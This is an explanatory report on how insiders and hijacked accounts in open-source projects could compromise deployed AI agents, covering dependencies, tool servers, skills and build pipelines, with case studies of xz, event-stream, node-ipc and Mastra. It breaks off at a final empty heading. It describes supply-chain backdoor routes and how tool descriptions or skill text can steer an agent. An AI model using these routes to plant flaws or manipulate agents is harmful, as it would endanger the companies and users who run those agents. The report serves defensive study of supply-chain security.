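# Insider contributions to open-source code as a route to compromising deployed AI agents

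## What an AI agent is built from and who can change it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model's output names an action, such as a web search or a payment. Other software performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next action. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and book travel. Much of the software around the model is open source, which means anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. An organisation that runs an agent therefore runs code written by people it has never met, and that code often has the same access to files, passwords and payment accounts as the agent.

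Software has worked this way for decades, mostly without trouble. The worry is that someone an open-source project has good reason to trust could deliberately add a flaw to its code. Ordinary updates could then carry the flaw to agents that run on that code. How far it would spread depends on which part of an agent the person can change and who reviews the change first.

### The layers of an agent stack

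The agent stack is everything a deployed agent runs on. Its central part is the model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. For most commercial agents, only the company that trained the model can change its weights. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers keep the weights private. Other developers publish their weights, so anyone can alter a copy and upload it to a public site such as Hugging Face.

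A model's weights are hard to check. A programmer can read code and work out what it does, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that nobody can do this with a trained model. An outsider also can't repeat the training and compare the files, because two runs of the same procedure produce different numbers. The remaining option is to test how the model behaves.

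Outsiders have more influence over the training data. Developers collect it from public web pages, data vendors, paid annotators who label examples, and records of how people use their products, and each source can change a small part of it. Software does much of the checking by filtering the data and removing duplicates. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a source can change its contents without notifying the developer who collects them.

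The agent framework is the code that runs the loop. It sends text to the model, picks the requested action out of the reply and calls the right tool. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang and Xu, 2025) reports more than 100 open-source frameworks on GitHub, the main site for hosting such code. By March 2026, 12,594 people had contributed code to 15 leading frameworks, according to *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026). LangChain had 5,362 of these contributors, and the median framework had 618. Contributors propose changes, but only the maintainers, a much smaller group, can accept them or publish a new version (LangChain calls its own maintainers a "small team").

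Frameworks in turn rely on packages, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as fetching a web page or checking that data has the right form. Each package has its own maintainers, who usually don't answer to anyone in the AI industry. In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 38 of the 51 Python agent frameworks they examined require the same data-checking package, pydantic.

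Agents also have two layers that other software lacks. One is the tool server, a program that offers an agent tools and describes them to it, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) notes that using a tool server differs from installing a package because the names and descriptions the server supplies go into the model's input and affect which tool the agent uses. Whoever runs the server can change that text, and if the server is on someone else's machine, the change takes effect without the agent's owner installing anything new.

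A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.43 million public skills. A skill's author can change the original at any time, but people commonly reuse skills by copying the files, and a copy can lose the record of its source and version. Often the only check is however much of the skill the person installing it chooses to read. This matters because an agent may follow a skill's text much as it follows its owner's instructions.

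The last part is the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into an installable file. Its instructions are code, so a maintainer with the right permissions can edit them. The pipeline also holds the credentials for publishing. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that someone who controls a pipeline can add code at this stage and still produce a validly signed file, because the legitimate system built it.

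### Direct and indirect dependencies

A dependency is software that other software needs. For example, the developer of a small travel-booking agent written in Python might pick three packages, each of which needs others.

| Package the developer picks | Purpose | Some of what it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| langgraph | runs the agent's loop | langchain-core, which needs pydantic |
| requests | talks to airline websites | urllib3, certifi, idna, charset-normalizer |
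| python-dateutil | interprets dates | six (a package; the name is not a count) |

The three packages in the left column are direct dependencies. The others are indirect dependencies, installed because another package needs them. The developer asked for three packages and got at least ten. One of them, certifi, supplies the list of certificate authorities the agent uses to verify that a website is genuine, and the developer may never have heard of it. In an ordinary Python program, all ten run in the same process, so code in any of them can read what the agent can read, including a traveller's card number.

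Real systems are far larger. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, covering everything from data collection to model serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which grow to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for each line in the projects themselves. This ratio is more informative than the totals, which describe the industry's shared base better than they describe any one product, since a single travel agent would not need the whole stack.

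Skills have no standard place to declare what they need, so a requirement may appear in a sentence of the instructions or in a script. Skills also reuse other skills. Jia and colleagues found that over 70% of the packages in their dependency graphs came in through such reuse, where a reader of the top-level skill would not see them.

An installer program downloads packages from a registry, which is a public store. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Every release has a version number, and the developer specifies either a range of acceptable versions (such as 2.0 or later, but below 3.0) or one exact version, which programmers call pinning. Given a range, the installer normally downloads the newest release that fits, even if it was published an hour ago. A pinned package stays at the same version until somebody changes the number.

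Among 1,223 dependency requirements in the frameworks that Huang and colleagues studied, 35.0% pinned an exact version, 25.5% set no limit, and the rest fell somewhere between. Leaving a version unpinned can be a reasonable choice, because a pin blocks security fixes as well as bad releases. A team that pins everything has to keep updating its pins, and libraries that pin too tightly cannot be installed together. The usual compromise is for libraries to declare ranges and for whoever runs the finished agent to keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. LangChain keeps a lockfile for its own developers, but that file does not apply when a company installs LangChain from PyPI, so the company has to keep its own.

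No lockfile covers every part of an agent. For example, a company that uses a model over the internet has no copy of the weights, and the provider can change or withdraw the model.

### One harmless change, from proposal to installation

The travel agent uses langchain-core, although the agent's developer did not ask for it. Suppose a volunteer notices that langchain-core crashes on an empty message. The fix takes a few lines.

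The volunteer copies the project's code to a personal GitHub account, writes a test that fails because of the bug, edits the code until the test passes, and opens a pull request, which is a request for the project to add the change to its own copy. LangChain's *Contributing* allows anyone to do this for typos and small fixes without asking first, but larger changes need a maintainer's prior approval. Nobody has had to trust the volunteer yet, because the volunteer can write only to the personal copy.

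Automated tests run next. Under the rules in LangChain's *Contributing to code*, short tests run on every pull request, and tests that contact outside services run on a schedule. At this step the project trusts a machine and the people who wrote the tests. Tests catch what their authors thought to look for, so a change can pass all of them and still do something they don't check for.

A maintainer then reads the change and merges it into the project's main code. This step can depend heavily on one person's judgement. At LangChain (2024), for instance, a single collaborator reviewed and merged a documentation change on 18 December, with 13 automated checks passed. Some projects require more review. The *Guidelines for Contributors* for Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts network connections, require two trusted reviewers to approve a change and a gatekeeper to look it over before merging.

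According to the same guidelines, reviewers' time is the project's most common bottleneck, and coding agents have made the shortage worse. In the forum thread *Is LangChain killing its own Innovation with gatekeeping?*, a member of the LangChain team replied to a complaint about slow reviews that proposals now take almost no effort to produce, so nearly all the burden falls on reviewers. To help busy maintainers spot familiar names, LangChain automatically puts a "trusted-contributor" label on proposals from anyone with five or more merged pull requests. The label is a sensible way to sort a queue and gives no power to merge, but a patient attacker can set out to become familiar, as did the person who planted the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library.

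The merged fix cannot reach any agent until the project publishes a release, a numbered version that others can install. A maintainer starts the release, and a workflow (a script that runs on GitHub's machines) builds the package and uploads it to PyPI. LangChain has configured PyPI to accept its packages only from one designated workflow in one designated repository, so there is no long-lived publishing key to steal. Security now depends on that workflow and on whoever can edit it. GitHub cautions that entering the wrong repository in the settings is equivalent to sharing a publishing key. PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) strongly recommends, but does not require, a further setting that can require chosen maintainers to approve each run by hand. PyPI's staff do not review the code before it goes public. A signed provenance attestation can record which workflow made the file,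 but it does not show whether the code is safe.

Finally, the travel company's server installs its packages. If the company's requirements allow a range of versions, the installer can pick up the fix on its next run without anyone at the company noticing. If a lockfile pins the old version, the server keeps that version until someone updates the lockfile. At this step the company trusts its installer, the registry, its own version rules and everyone upstream. Perhaps only two people, the volunteer and the maintainer, have read the new lines, and neither works for the company.

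### Who controls what

Three groups share control of an AI agent. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, control the weights and choose the training data. Makers of agent frameworks control the framework's code, dependency list and build pipeline. The organisations that deploy agents, such as the travel company, choose the framework and its version, connect tool servers, install skills and decide which accounts the agent may use. A company can belong to more than one group. OpenAI and Google, for example, both train models and publish open-source frameworks.

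When the groups are separate, each sees only part of the product. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose business customers set up agents on its platform. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use these agents, and customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. The maintainers of a package like certifi belong to none of the three groups, though their code may run in the products of each.

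*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives component suppliers no trust in its table of actors, yet it describes the layer of installed tools, packages and models as running on the assumption that they are benign. Both descriptions are fair, and the gap between them is widest for an insider, a person to whom a project or company has knowingly given authority and who uses it against the project's users. An insider does not have to break in, because the steps that carried the volunteer's fix to the travel company would also carry a planted flaw. How much harm can a trusted contributor do to the agents that use the code, and what would stop it?

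## The xz backdoor: a contributor who earned trust and abused it

The best-documented insider in open source is someone who used the name Jia Tan and showed no apparent interest in AI. Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a small file-compression project, and became one of its two maintainers. In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that would have let its author take control of other people's servers. A Microsoft developer found it because his logins had become slow. The project's mailing list and code history are public, so anyone can check what people knew when they decided to trust Tan.

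### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008 with some help. It spread into Linux distributions, the operating systems that groups such as Debian and Red Hat assemble from thousands of open-source projects. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. Collin maintained the code alone and unpaid.

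According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) by Russ Cox, a researcher at Google, Tan's first patch reached the mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a settings file for text editors and was harmless, as were the patches that followed. Tan was also building a record on other projects. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, counts more than 500 patches from the account to several projects, including xz.

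Complaints began in April 2022, when a user called Jigar Kumar wrote that patches sat on the list for years. Kumar cited one of Tan's patches as the example, although Collin had already merged four others from Tan. On 19 May a user called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role.

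In June the messages turned harsh. Kumar wrote that the project would not progress "until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that he was sorry but that the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

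Cox thinks the pressure worked, and it probably helped. But Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan before the harsh messages arrived, because Tan had been helping him privately. Corbet (2024), in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, cautions against blaming the whole affair on one man's overwork. Paid and rested maintainers also welcome help from strangers, and open source depends on that help. On this view, a patient attacker could have become trusted in many other important projects.

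Tan could merge changes directly by the end of December 2022. Cox dates Tan's first release to 18 March 2023. Two days later Tan arranged to receive the xz reports from Google's automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub, where Tan controlled it. Each step relieved Collin of a chore.

The fullest measurement of Tan's work comes from Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*. They collected 1,020 commits (saved changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. They sorted the emails, reviews and discussions by hand and used a program to label each changed line as code, documentation, tests or translation. Tan mainly contributed code in 2022, did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, such as work on translations and the build system, and went back to coding in early 2024. Over the whole period, documentation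 and translation made up more of Tan's contribution than source code did. They put Tan's involvement at 2.6 years, though their start and end dates, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are about 2.4 years apart.

Only eight of the commits were malicious. Collin later reviewed Tan's work commit by commit and wrote notes for Tukaani, the group that publishes xz. He marked most commits "OK". For others, he noted a memory leak, a copy-and-paste mistake, or an addition that he thought useless but had accepted because Tan kept insisting. Nothing in this record before 2024 would have given a reasonable maintainer grounds to refuse Tan. Przymus and Durieux list some things that look odd in hindsight, including how quickly Tan's expertise seemed to change and how much time Tan gave the project, but they add that keen volunteers often look the same.

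Earned trust is an effective means of attack because a maintainer can judge a contributor by little except past work, and an attacker can make that work as good as it needs to be. Earning the trust takes a lot of work, though. Tan did about 28 months of mostly real work before adding the hidden files on 23 February 2024.

### Why the release differed from the repository

Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The backdoor worked only in the release archives, the packed files that distributions download and build from, so building xz from the public repository produced a clean library.

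For many older C projects, including xz, a legitimate release archive contains files that the repository lacks. The repository holds the code as programmers write it, but building these projects also requires files that special tools generate. The maintainer runs the tools and packs the results into the archive to spare users the trouble, so people who notice a difference between the archive and the repository have no reason to worry about it.

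Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, confirms that Tan created and signed both archives. Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, stored as test data, but the part that activated it was only in the archives. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes this as an attack on the build and notes that malicious changes to the library's ordinary source code would have been obvious.

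The archives had valid signatures that correctly identified Tan as their maker, but this offered no protection because Tan was the attacker. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about government software supply chains, records participants' view that buyers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open source trust the source code and the process that delivers it. Anyone could read xz's source code, but in practice one person at a computer handled its delivery.

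### Why a compression library could reach the login service

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to a distant server. Most Linux servers use a program called OpenSSH for this, which does not need xz. However, Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to tell systemd, the program that starts and stops services, when it is ready. The modified version sends that message through a systemd library, which needed xz's library.

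So when the login service started, xz's code ran inside it with the same privileges. Nobody had planned this connection, which arose because Debian wanted a status message and systemd's developers wanted compression for other purposes. The travel-booking agent depends on certifi in a similar way. Distributions that left OpenSSH unmodified, such as Arch and Gentoo, were not exposed by this route.

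With the backdoor in place, someone holding a particular secret key could run commands on the server without logging in.

On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading xz, as part of a general effort to cut the library's dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March. According to Cox, the change would apparently have defeated the attack, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that it led the attacker to hurry.

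### Slow logins

A new xz release reaches most servers through a distribution, which usually first tests it for weeks or months in versions meant for developers. Debian added 5.6.0 to its "unstable" branch on 26 February and to its "testing" branch on 5 March. Meanwhile, Tan was writing to Richard Jones, a Red Hat employee, to get the release into Fedora, another distribution.

On 4 March people working on Red Hat's distributions began to see errors, caused by the backdoor, from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan published a supposed fix unrelated to the real cause, then quietly changed the backdoor in version 5.6.1. Later that month a user called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Securelist reports that when a Debian developer questioned how the update was being handled, one of these accounts replied that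 fixing the Valgrind errors mattered more than a policy debate. Debian updated on 27 March.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while investigating problems on machines running Debian's unstable branch. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes Valgrind errors and logins that used too much processor time. A rejected login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund traced the extra time to xz's library and at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but he then found the backdoor in the project's own releases.

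Freund privately warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version of xz that day. He published his findings on 29 March. The bad releases had reached Debian's two development branches, Fedora's development version, the Fedora 40 beta, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new software continuously. They had not reached the stable versions of Debian or Red Hat's commercial Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

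### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. The account made the malicious commits and signed both releases, but this does not quite prove that the person who earned Collin's trust also abused it. Freund considered whether someone had broken into the committer's computer, but thought this less likely because the committer had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

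Securelist sets out three hypotheses. A small team could have run the operation from the beginning, one person could have played all the parts, or Tan could have been a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. In the third case, Kumar and Ens may just have been impatient users. Part of the evidence for a late change of plan is that Tan made the malicious commits of February and March at hours when the account had rarely been active before. But a rushed attacker could also have worked unusual hours, as could a team with a specialist who did only this part.

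Two other facts make a sudden takeover less likely. Collin's review for Tukaani dates the first change that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024, a month before the odd hours began. Jansen, who pressed Debian to take the bad release, had contributed a speed improvement in June 2023 that the backdoor later depended on. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether that improvement was genuine. If it was part of the plan, the plan was at least nine months old, and Tan is more likely to have been an insider from the beginning.

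The evidence that someone invented the helper accounts is strong but circumstantial. Cox calls this likely and cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) found that some of the accounts' encryption keys dated from the day of their first message or a few days before, though a user can make a new key for an old address. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new users on the mailing list during the 2022 phase, six of whom were active only then, but found no direct link between the accounts. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern fitted a network of fake accounts but could be a coincidence. So many coincidences would be surprising.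 Even if all the accounts were fake, though, that would not show how many people were behind them.

State backing is a weaker inference. It rests mostly on the operation's patience and skill, which suggest that somebody was paying for it. Corbet finds a state sponsor plausible but says that this is speculation. Some people tried to infer Tan's location from the time zones recorded in commits, because a few of Tan's seemed to come from a different zone than the rest. A participant in a mailing-list discussion hosted by Openwall (2024) checked the suspicious commits and called the clue a "red herring". Collin says that he and Tan sometimes agreed to record commits in each other's names, and that some routine commands reset the recorded time. A user can also set a computer to any time zone.

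*Beneath the Mask* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that the deception probably extended beyond both xz and the Jia Tan persona. Mastronardi (2026) wrote in *Half a Second*, a July 2026 book about the case, that the operator "has never been identified". No public attribution appears to have followed.

### Whether the case shows that open source works

Corbet describes two common reactions. Some people said the open-source community had caught a sophisticated attack before it did any damage, and others said only incredible luck had prevented a disaster. He thinks both are right, which is easiest to see if we separate review before a release from investigation after something goes wrong.

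For 33 days after the release of xz 5.6.0, anyone could download the archive and compare it with the repository, but nobody reported the difference. Hardly anyone was looking at xz, so it lacked the review that is often said to make open code safe. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers in the final months before the discovery and 322 afterwards.

The investigation went much better because Freund did not need a vendor's permission to take apart the login service on his own machine. He could trace the delay from there to the library and then to the project's published files. A customer using a closed product might have noticed the same half-second delay but would have had a much harder time explaining it. Distributions could then remove the bad version within hours. However, GitHub made the work harder by blocking access to the xz repository just when people wanted to study it.

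It was lucky that the backdoor had noticeable symptoms. Freund wrote that he looked because a step was slow, and a backdoor need not cause a half-second delay. He also had to be running a development version of Debian and to care about the delay. Other people had a chance to find the backdoor too. The Valgrind errors had been visible for more than three weeks, and several people had noticed them, but they accepted Tan's explanation, as people normally do when a project's maintainer says a problem is fixed. Somebody would probably have found the backdoor eventually, but it is much less clear that anybody would have found it before the Red Hat release at the end of April that Przymus and Durieux think Tan was aiming for.

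Detection may now depend less on chance. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier one and correctly marked the changes as malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, described the same changes but judged them harmless based on its own descriptions. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but xz was already a famous case, and a test on a single known backdoor gives little evidence about false alarms.

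The case also doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody can study a backdoor that hasn't been found. Corbet says that few attempts of this kind on core projects have been detected. Securelist reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, soon identified similar approaches to other projects.

### What AI projects have in common with xz

The xz backdoor would have threatened AI companies in the same way as banks and hospitals, because they all run Linux servers. It was not an attack on AI, and it did not touch models, training data or agents' tools.

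Several of the conditions that made the xz backdoor possible recur in AI projects. Agent frameworks rely on small outside packages, whose code usually runs with the agent's privileges, just as xz's code ran with the privileges of the login service. Busy reviewers also have to rely on their familiarity with a contributor. Less than six months after Tan's first patch arrived, Collin had merged four of Tan's patches, one short of the five that earn LangChain's "trusted-contributor" label. Tan eventually got the power to merge by building this kind of record.

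The release step differs more. LangChain's releases come from an automated workflow, so a maintainer could not add a file on a personal computer, as Tan did. The attacker would need to change the workflow or the repository, where other people are more likely to see it. But release systems have other weaknesses. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who started with a leaked key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many companies' language models, and ended by hijacking a release pipeline and publishing a malicious release on PyPI. They used stolen credentials, so they did not need to earn anyone's trust. The same month, Markovic (2026), in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, reported a tampered extension for Anthropic's coding agent on Open VSX, a public store for editor add-ons. In both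 cases, as with xz, the version people could install differed from what the software's makers had written.

AI projects may have less time than xz did to catch a malicious release. Debian and Fedora put new releases through development versions first, and this delay is the main reason the backdoor never reached most servers. PyPI has no such stage, so a company that doesn't pin its package versions can have a malicious release running in its agents within hours, long before anyone investigates a slowdown, as Freund did a few weeks after the xz release.

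## Insiders, hijacked accounts and outsiders

A company's insiders are usually employees or contractors whom it has interviewed, identified and given a login. Open-source projects have no equivalent staff list. Thousands of people have contributed to LangChain, and the project hired very few of them. Jia Tan sent patches to xz for about 14 months before getting permission to merge changes, and nobody there seems to have known who Tan was. It isn't obvious when such a contributor stops being an outsider.

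### Where the line falls

An insider is most clearly defined as someone who uses authority that a project knowingly gave them against the project's users. This authority is the power to accept changes, publish releases, or control the accounts and build pipeline that do so. Someone who can only propose changes is an outsider, however many proposals the project has accepted, because a maintainer can still refuse the next one. LangChain's "trusted-contributor" label therefore does not make someone an insider.

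"Knowingly" means that the project intended this account holder to have the authority, even if it didn't know the person's real name or plans. If the project had to know the person's plans, nobody who joined to betray it would count as an insider, since all such people hide their plans.

A hijacked account is a legitimate account or credential held by someone who was never given it. Outsiders, who have no authority, can propose a harmful change and hope a maintainer accepts it, or publish a package under a name that resembles a popular package's.

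These distinctions matter because each group has to be stopped by different checks. A physical security key can keep a thief out of a maintainer's account, but it can't stop a malicious maintainer, who has the key. Careful review of proposals does little to stop someone who can merge without review. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) makes a similar point about GitHub's decision to let maintainers restrict who may open pull requests. The restriction reduces the large number of poor submissions, but it would not have stopped xz or Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages, because both sets of malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted.

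### event-stream: a stranger asked for the package

event-stream is a JavaScript package for handling streams of data. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it by 2018 but still owned it, along with more than 400 other packages on npm. According to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), 3,931 other packages used it. Someone with the username right9ctrl offered to take over the work. "So I gave it to him", Tarr explained later, in a comment that *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) reproduces.

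Tarr gave full publishing rights to right9ctrl, who made some harmless changes and on 9 September added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which was also harmless at the time. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared containing malicious code, and people who installed event-stream began to receive it too.

The code had no effect on most machines. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built their app, the code altered it to steal the keys of customers who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay released several affected versions.

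The attack was discovered by accident, after a developer reported an unexpected warning on 29 October about an outdated encryption function in nodemon, a package that used event-stream. Another user suspected an attack three weeks later. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. (Red Hat's *Malicious dependencies in the nodejs ecosystem (event-stream)* gives about two weeks, which doesn't fit Snyk's dates.) Tarr could not remove the bad release himself because he had given away his publishing rights.

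right9ctrl was an insider. Tarr meant to give the authority to that account, even though he knew almost nothing about its holder. The case is often told as a smaller version of xz, and CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, says that the newcomer first won Tarr's trust with a series of useful contributions. But in Snyk's timeline those contributions come after the handover. If Snyk is right, the attacker needed an offer of help and very little patience.

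Tarr's *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) explains why he agreed. He had written the package for fun, no longer used it, and got nothing for maintaining it. He compared the job to his promotion from dishwasher to cook, which brought much more responsibility for an extra 50 cents an hour, except that maintaining the package brought no extra pay. Sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common among npm developers for years, and he had done it before. He warned that many other packages had become burdens to their authors, and said that companies should pay maintainers or help with the work.

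Tarr's critics reasonably asked why he would give a popular package to a stranger, but he was the only person who could have refused. The thousands of projects that used event-stream had no say, and Red Hat describes npm as having negligible resources for oversight.

### colors, faker and node-ipc: owners against their own users

In January 2022 Marak Squires deliberately broke two npm packages that he had written and maintained for years. Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* reports that colors, which prints coloured text, had more than 3.3 billion downloads and that over 19,000 projects depended on it. Squires added an endless loop to colors that made programs using it print "LIBERTY" and then gibberish. He also removed the working code from faker, which generates made-up data for tests.

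Developers at first suspected a hijacked account, because other npm packages had recently been hijacked. But Squires had announced in November 2020 that he would no longer support big companies for free, and that they should pay him a six-figure salary or maintain their own copies. He gave Sonatype no definite motive when it asked, but it is safe to infer that he was protesting. In a tweet quoted by Gizmodo, he said that npm had restored an earlier version of faker and that GitHub had suspended his account. Sonatype later found the account accessible again.

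Brandon Nozaki Miller, who maintained node-ipc, went further in March 2022. *CVE-2022-23812 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that some versions of node-ipc overwrote the files of users in Russia and Belarus with a heart emoji. Later versions included a separate package named peacenotwar. Snyk describes the attack as a protest that began on 8 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

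These cases don't fit the definition easily, because nobody had appointed either man and both controlled their packages as owners. But an owner has more power over users than any appointed maintainer, so it would be odd to call only the maintainer an insider. It is better to treat an owner's authority as coming from the project itself. CNCF's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest* reaches the same result by classifying the case under "malicious maintainer".

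Squires was free to stop work, which would not have been an attack, but he published an update that he knew would break the programs of people who installed it. Emptying faker is a less clear case because it looks more like withdrawing a gift, although that change also reached users as an update. Miller's cause had wide support, but the people who lost files were still users of his package.

Checks on newcomers would not have helped in Miller's case, because no newcomer was involved. It is also hard to know how far to distrust a maintainer's other work afterwards. CNCF notes a debate about what to do with Miller's other popular packages, which together had 4 million downloads, although nobody had accused him of sabotaging them.

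### Mastra: rights that nobody took back

Mastra is an open-source JavaScript framework for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026, attackers used one npm account to publish malicious versions of almost all of Mastra's packages. Corneci (2026) reports in *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* that the account belonged to a former contributor who had published early test releases in late 2024 and early 2025. The contributor then stopped, but Mastra never revoked the account's publishing rights, and npm does not cancel unused rights.

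Microsoft (2026) published the most detailed account. On the morning of 16 June, someone uploaded a package to npm that imitated dayjs, a date library with about 57 million downloads a week. The first version contained only genuine dayjs code, but a second version, uploaded at 01:01 UTC the next day, contained malware. At 01:20, new versions of Mastra's packages began to appear, each with the imitation added as a dependency. Microsoft counted more than 140 of them, and Mastra's repair covered 142. According to Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover*, the attackers published them all in under 90 minutes.

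The malware ran during installation, so it could affect developers who never used the package. It collected browsing history, checked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, and let the attackers run further programs on the machine. On some machines they installed a second backdoor to keep their access. Corneci points out that computers used to build agents are also likely to hold the keys a company uses to pay for language models. Anyone whose lockfile pinned earlier versions was probably safe.

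Microsoft noticed the attack because the release of the main package was unusual. Someone had published it by hand, instead of through the automated pipeline Mastra had used for every earlier version. The publishing account now had an anonymous email address, and Mastra's public repository contained no matching change. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the release at 01:28, eight minutes after it was published, though an analyst may have recognized the attack later. npm removed the malicious packages and cut off the attackers' access, and Mastra published clean versions the same day.

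On 19 June Microsoft added that it had "high confidence" the attackers were Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mostly targets the financial sector and steals cryptocurrency to raise revenue. Its evidence is that the group had used the same backdoor, servers and methods in earlier campaigns. Before Microsoft's attribution, Corneci had noticed a close resemblance to an attack earlier in the year on axios, a very popular JavaScript package, but declined to name anyone. Microsoft also blames Sapphire Sleet for the axios attack. The attribution is persuasive, but Microsoft does not explain how the group got into the account.

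The evidence indicates that the Mastra attacker hijacked a former contributor's account. Microsoft describes a takeover, and Corneci notes that the account's email address had changed from the contributor's original one. If the former contributor had personally used the forgotten rights, it would have been an insider attack, because Mastra had knowingly given those rights and never withdrew them.

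Security companies do not always distinguish insiders from hijacked accounts. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* argues that the attackers of xz and of the npm packages axios, debug and chalk all treated legitimacy as an asset to use once, at the best moment. This explains well why trusted positions are valuable, but Tan built up a reputation over two years, whereas the other attackers deceived honest maintainers and used the maintainers' reputations.

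| Case | Who acted | Who had granted the authority | Missing check | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | a new maintainer | the previous owner | a second person to approve the handover and releases | insider |
| colors and faker, 2022 | their owner | nobody; he ran them himself | a second person to approve releases | insider |
| node-ipc, 2022 | its owner | nobody; he ran it himself | a second person to approve releases | insider |
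| xz, 2024 | a co-maintainer | the original maintainer | a comparison of the release with the repository | insider |
| axios, 2026 | a North Korean group | the project, to an honest maintainer | a release step that one stolen login could not complete | hijacked account |
| Mastra, 2026 | a North Korean group | the project, to a former contributor | removal of unused rights; a rule that only the pipeline may publish | hijacked account |

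A second approver would have made most of these attacks harder, whichever kind they were. Many projects have no second person to ask, however.

### How common each kind is

Public totals give little information about who is behind malicious packages. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a Google report (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), cites Open Source Security Foundation figures in which the number of identified malicious packages rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025 and now runs into the thousands. The total does not separate insiders, hijacked accounts and lookalike names, so it can't be used to calculate the share of each.

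Individual cases do suggest that insider attacks are less common than the other kinds. The four in the table span six years. Vanderlee and Carrera discuss several of the largest open-source attacks of 2025 and early 2026, and they never name an insider when they explain how the attackers got in. A group called TeamPCP exploited badly configured build pipelines to obtain secrets, then spread software that stole more of them. In the axios case, attackers tricked a maintainer. The sample is small, and Google chose the attacks for their impact, but if insider attacks were much more common than they appear, at least one would probably be among them.

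The answer also depends on what is counted. Mastra can be counted as one attack by one group or as 142 malicious packages. A person can register hundreds of lookalike names in an afternoon, and most of them may never fool anyone, so counting packages gives most weight to the attacks that take the least effort. Counting downloads isn't much better. Snyk associates event-stream's malicious code with 8 million downloads, but the code was written to steal from the users of a single app.

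### The case for worrying most about patient insiders

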